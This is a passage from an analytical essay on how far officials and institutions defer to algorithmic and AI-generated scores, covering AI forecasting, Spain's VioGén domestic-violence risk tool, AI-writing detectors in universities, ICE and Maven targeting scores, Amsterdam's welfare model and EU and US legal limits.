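de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By August he considered them close, with bots in five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, though he works with a company that makes one. These systems are almost certainly better than officials who estimate alone, given how overconfident Friedman's NATO officials were.

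Institutions mostly need conditional forecasts, such as what a defendant will do if a bail judge releases him. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best people. Both AI systems and people have also underestimated progress in AI. Early in the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year. AI solved one that year.

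### How people read a confident answer

Accuracy matters less to an institution if its staff cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy. They were less confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure" and more confident when it was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

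The team also rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and people's judgements then became more accurate. People also responded sensibly to expressed doubt in Sunnie Kim's experiment with medical questions. But a supplier decides how much doubt the model's answers express and how long its explanations are. Taking length as a sign of care works fairly well with human colleagues, who seldom write three paragraphs about something they have not thought about, but a model can easily generate that much text without any such thought.

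### Spain's score for domestic violence

Spain has the longest record of officials following a score of this kind. Its Interior Ministry launched VioGén, a statistical questionnaire much simpler than a language model, in July 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police answer questions such as whether he used a weapon, and the program rates the risk that he will attack her again. The rating determines how much protection she gets, from occasional checks to regular patrols by her home. Judges may also use it when considering restraining orders. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

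Officers accept the program's rating about 95% of the time. Spanish officials gave the New York Times that figure for an investigation reprinted in Malaysia's Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the same figure, citing a 2014 Spanish study. Nobody seems to have published a more detailed breakdown, such as how often officers changed a "low" rating and whether they were right to.

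The figure is weaker evidence of deference than it looks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, a 2026 paper on classifying AI risks, describes officers as having the power to raise the score, so an officer who thinks a rating is too high has no way to record a lower one. Officers also fill in the answers themselves, so some of the agreement may arise because those answers already reflect their view of the case. A record of the officer's own rating, made before the program shows one, would settle whether officers defer to the program.

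Workload probably matters too. A higher rating commits the police to patrols they may not have the staff for, and Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when they are busy. If fear of blame were the only factor, we would expect officers to raise ratings often, because the mistake that reaches the newspapers is a low rating followed by a murder.

Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the program had assessed. A judicial review covered 98 of these cases, and the New York Times found that 55 of the women in them had been rated at negligible or low risk. Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her in 2022, had been rated low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) misreports the finding as 55 of 247, which lowers the share of women rated at negligible or low risk from 56% to 22%.

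Even the correct fraction is hard to interpret without knowing how many women had low ratings. About 85% of women with active cases in November 2024 were in the lower categories, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If that share was typical, 85% of the women accounted for 56% of the reviewed killings, and a woman in the higher categories was roughly four times as likely to be killed as one in the lower categories, although she had more protection. The rating was therefore informative. Of the women rated negligible, 8% later reported further harm, as did 14% of those rated low.

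Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such instruments, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was "among the best things available" (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*). Most studies of its accuracy are by people who helped build it, as Eticas complains, and the ministry did not accept Eticas's offer of a free independent audit.

A new version, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025. Police must enter more information, and the program can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. Dropping the label is sensible because an officer might read "no risk" as permission to close the file. The new wording can therefore change how police treat a woman even if the danger she faces stays the same. Sanz Gallardo argues that the rating works as a "pre-decision" because each level comes with a fixed set of police measures. The rating would still work this way if the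 predictions were more accurate.

### Accusing students of using AI

Universities use software that estimates how much of an essay a language model wrote. The best-known program, from Turnitin, shows the percentage of the text it attributes to AI, but a lecturer can easily misread "40%" as a 40% chance that the student cheated.

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that even at the company's claimed false alarm rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Other detectors had much higher false alarm rates. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023, after reporting that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If 200 of 1,000 essays were written by AI, that detector would flag 52 of them, along with 72 written by people. Weixin Liang and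 colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors classed 61% of the essays as AI-generated.

The closest thing to a measure of how often institutions follow a detector's score comes from the Australian Catholic University. ABC News reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Some students had to hand over notes and internet search histories to clear themselves, which put them in a similar position to people who received Robodebt letters. The remaining three-quarters of referrals do not measure the software's accuracy, because they include students who confessed and may include some who could not prove their innocence. The university stopped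 using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

### Scores for addresses

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a Palantir program called ELITE, according to documents and court testimony described by the news site 404 Media in January 2026. The program maps possible targets for deportation and gives each person's address a confidence score of up to 100. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems also includes a "Hurricane Score", which estimates how likely a person under the agency's monitoring is to abscond.

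No public record shows how often officers act on either score, although researchers did obtain such records for the detention tool that the agency changed in 2017. The address score should be easy to check, because officers who go to a house usually learn the same day whether the person lives there. Errors are also easier to see than false alarms on a bail checklist, since a wrong address sends armed officers to a stranger's door. The agency could count how many addresses scored at 90 were right, but it has not published such a count.

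### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir also supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence and which the American military uses to find and select targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people in one Army unit used it to match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite reports that commanders used it extensively in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

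One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so officials have said almost nothing publicly about the cause. Press reports citing unnamed US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.

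Palantir's denial and the officials' complaint could both be true. If a database still listed the building under an old use, the software could have processed the entry as designed, and staff working at that speed could have approved it without looking at a recent image. The Pentagon holds the records that would show whether this happened, including what the screen displayed and how long anyone looked at it.

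The confidence threshold a commander chooses can matter as much as the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that the Israeli system Lavender, which generated lists of suspected fighters in Gaza, reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted. They also describe the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under stress, rejected the computer's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

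### The model that Amsterdam dropped

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported its history in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city left nationality and gender out of the model, hired outside consultants and asked a council of welfare recipients for its views. The council opposed the project.

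The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers adjusted the weights of the training data until the difference largely disappeared, then tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023. In that trial, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000.

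Amsterdam compared the tool with the staff it would replace, which most institutions never do. It did this before the model had become routine, so the city didn't need to defend the model to justify past decisions. The Dutch childcare scandal was also still recent, so a politician could, unusually, expect more blame for keeping a score than for abandoning it.

### Legal limits on the weight of a score

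European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Lenders used to avoid this rule easily. A credit agency calculated the score and a bank employee refused the loan, so each could say the other was responsible. When a German woman whose bank had turned her down asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA replied that the method was a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision.

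In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The test is how much the lender relies on the score in practice, so a figure like the rate at which police follow VioGén's scores becomes legal evidence, although separate rules cover much police work. In February 2025 the same court held that people are also entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how such a system used their data, but neither ruling requires the score to be accurate.

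The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier must declare. Article 14 also requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and overrule their output. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* concludes that VioGén is probably high-risk, because police use it to assess who may become a victim of crime. The Act excludes military systems such as Maven.

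The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that there is no official method for calculating it. Suppliers may also argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk in its particular use. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which companies choose the calculation that exempts them from the rules. Systems that profile individuals cannot use this exemption, so most scores about people should remain covered.

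These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as policing, credit and welfare. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already in service. Until then, Article 14 does little for a woman whom VioGén rates today, and it may do little afterwards, since Spanish officers already have the training and the power to overrule the score. Overruling scores more often does not always help either, since the bail judges did worse than their algorithm.

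American federal courts are considering a rule, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, that would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness. A judge could admit the output only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule would nearly reverse the English presumption that a computer was working, because the party relying on the output would have to show that it is reliable.

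Public comment on the rule closed in February 2026. The procedure for changing the federal rules prevents it from taking effect before December 2027. It would not cover many of the scores described here, because the rules of evidence do not govern federal bail or sentencing hearings.

### Will AI figures carry more weight than older ones?

Some features of the new systems should give their numbers more authority. A checklist gives only a total, but a language model can add a fluent justification, and people trust longer justifications more. The numbers also take so little work to produce that an agency can score every file instead of only the difficult ones. Staff then see a number before they have formed a view, as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions did. The numbers are also harder to challenge, because nobody can recalculate a model's 70% the way a lawyer can re-add the points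 on Kentucky's checklist.

Other features of AI-produced scores should reduce trust in them. Chatbots make mistakes that users notice, and people in Dietvorst's experiments abandoned a good model after seeing it err. Anyone can ask two models the same question and get different answers, much as a business school can point to a ranking that places it higher. The public also dislikes AI most in law and social welfare, where institutions use many of these scores.

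These restraints work only on people who can see the errors or the rival figure. Someone using a chatbot can see both, but a Spanish police officer sees one score on an official form and rarely learns what happened to the women whose ratings seemed fine. The AI figures with the most authority will therefore probably be the ones built into a procedure with a single supplier, whether or not they are the most accurate. The best forecasting systems have a public record and are ranked beside their rivals, but no official is obliged to look at their forecasts.
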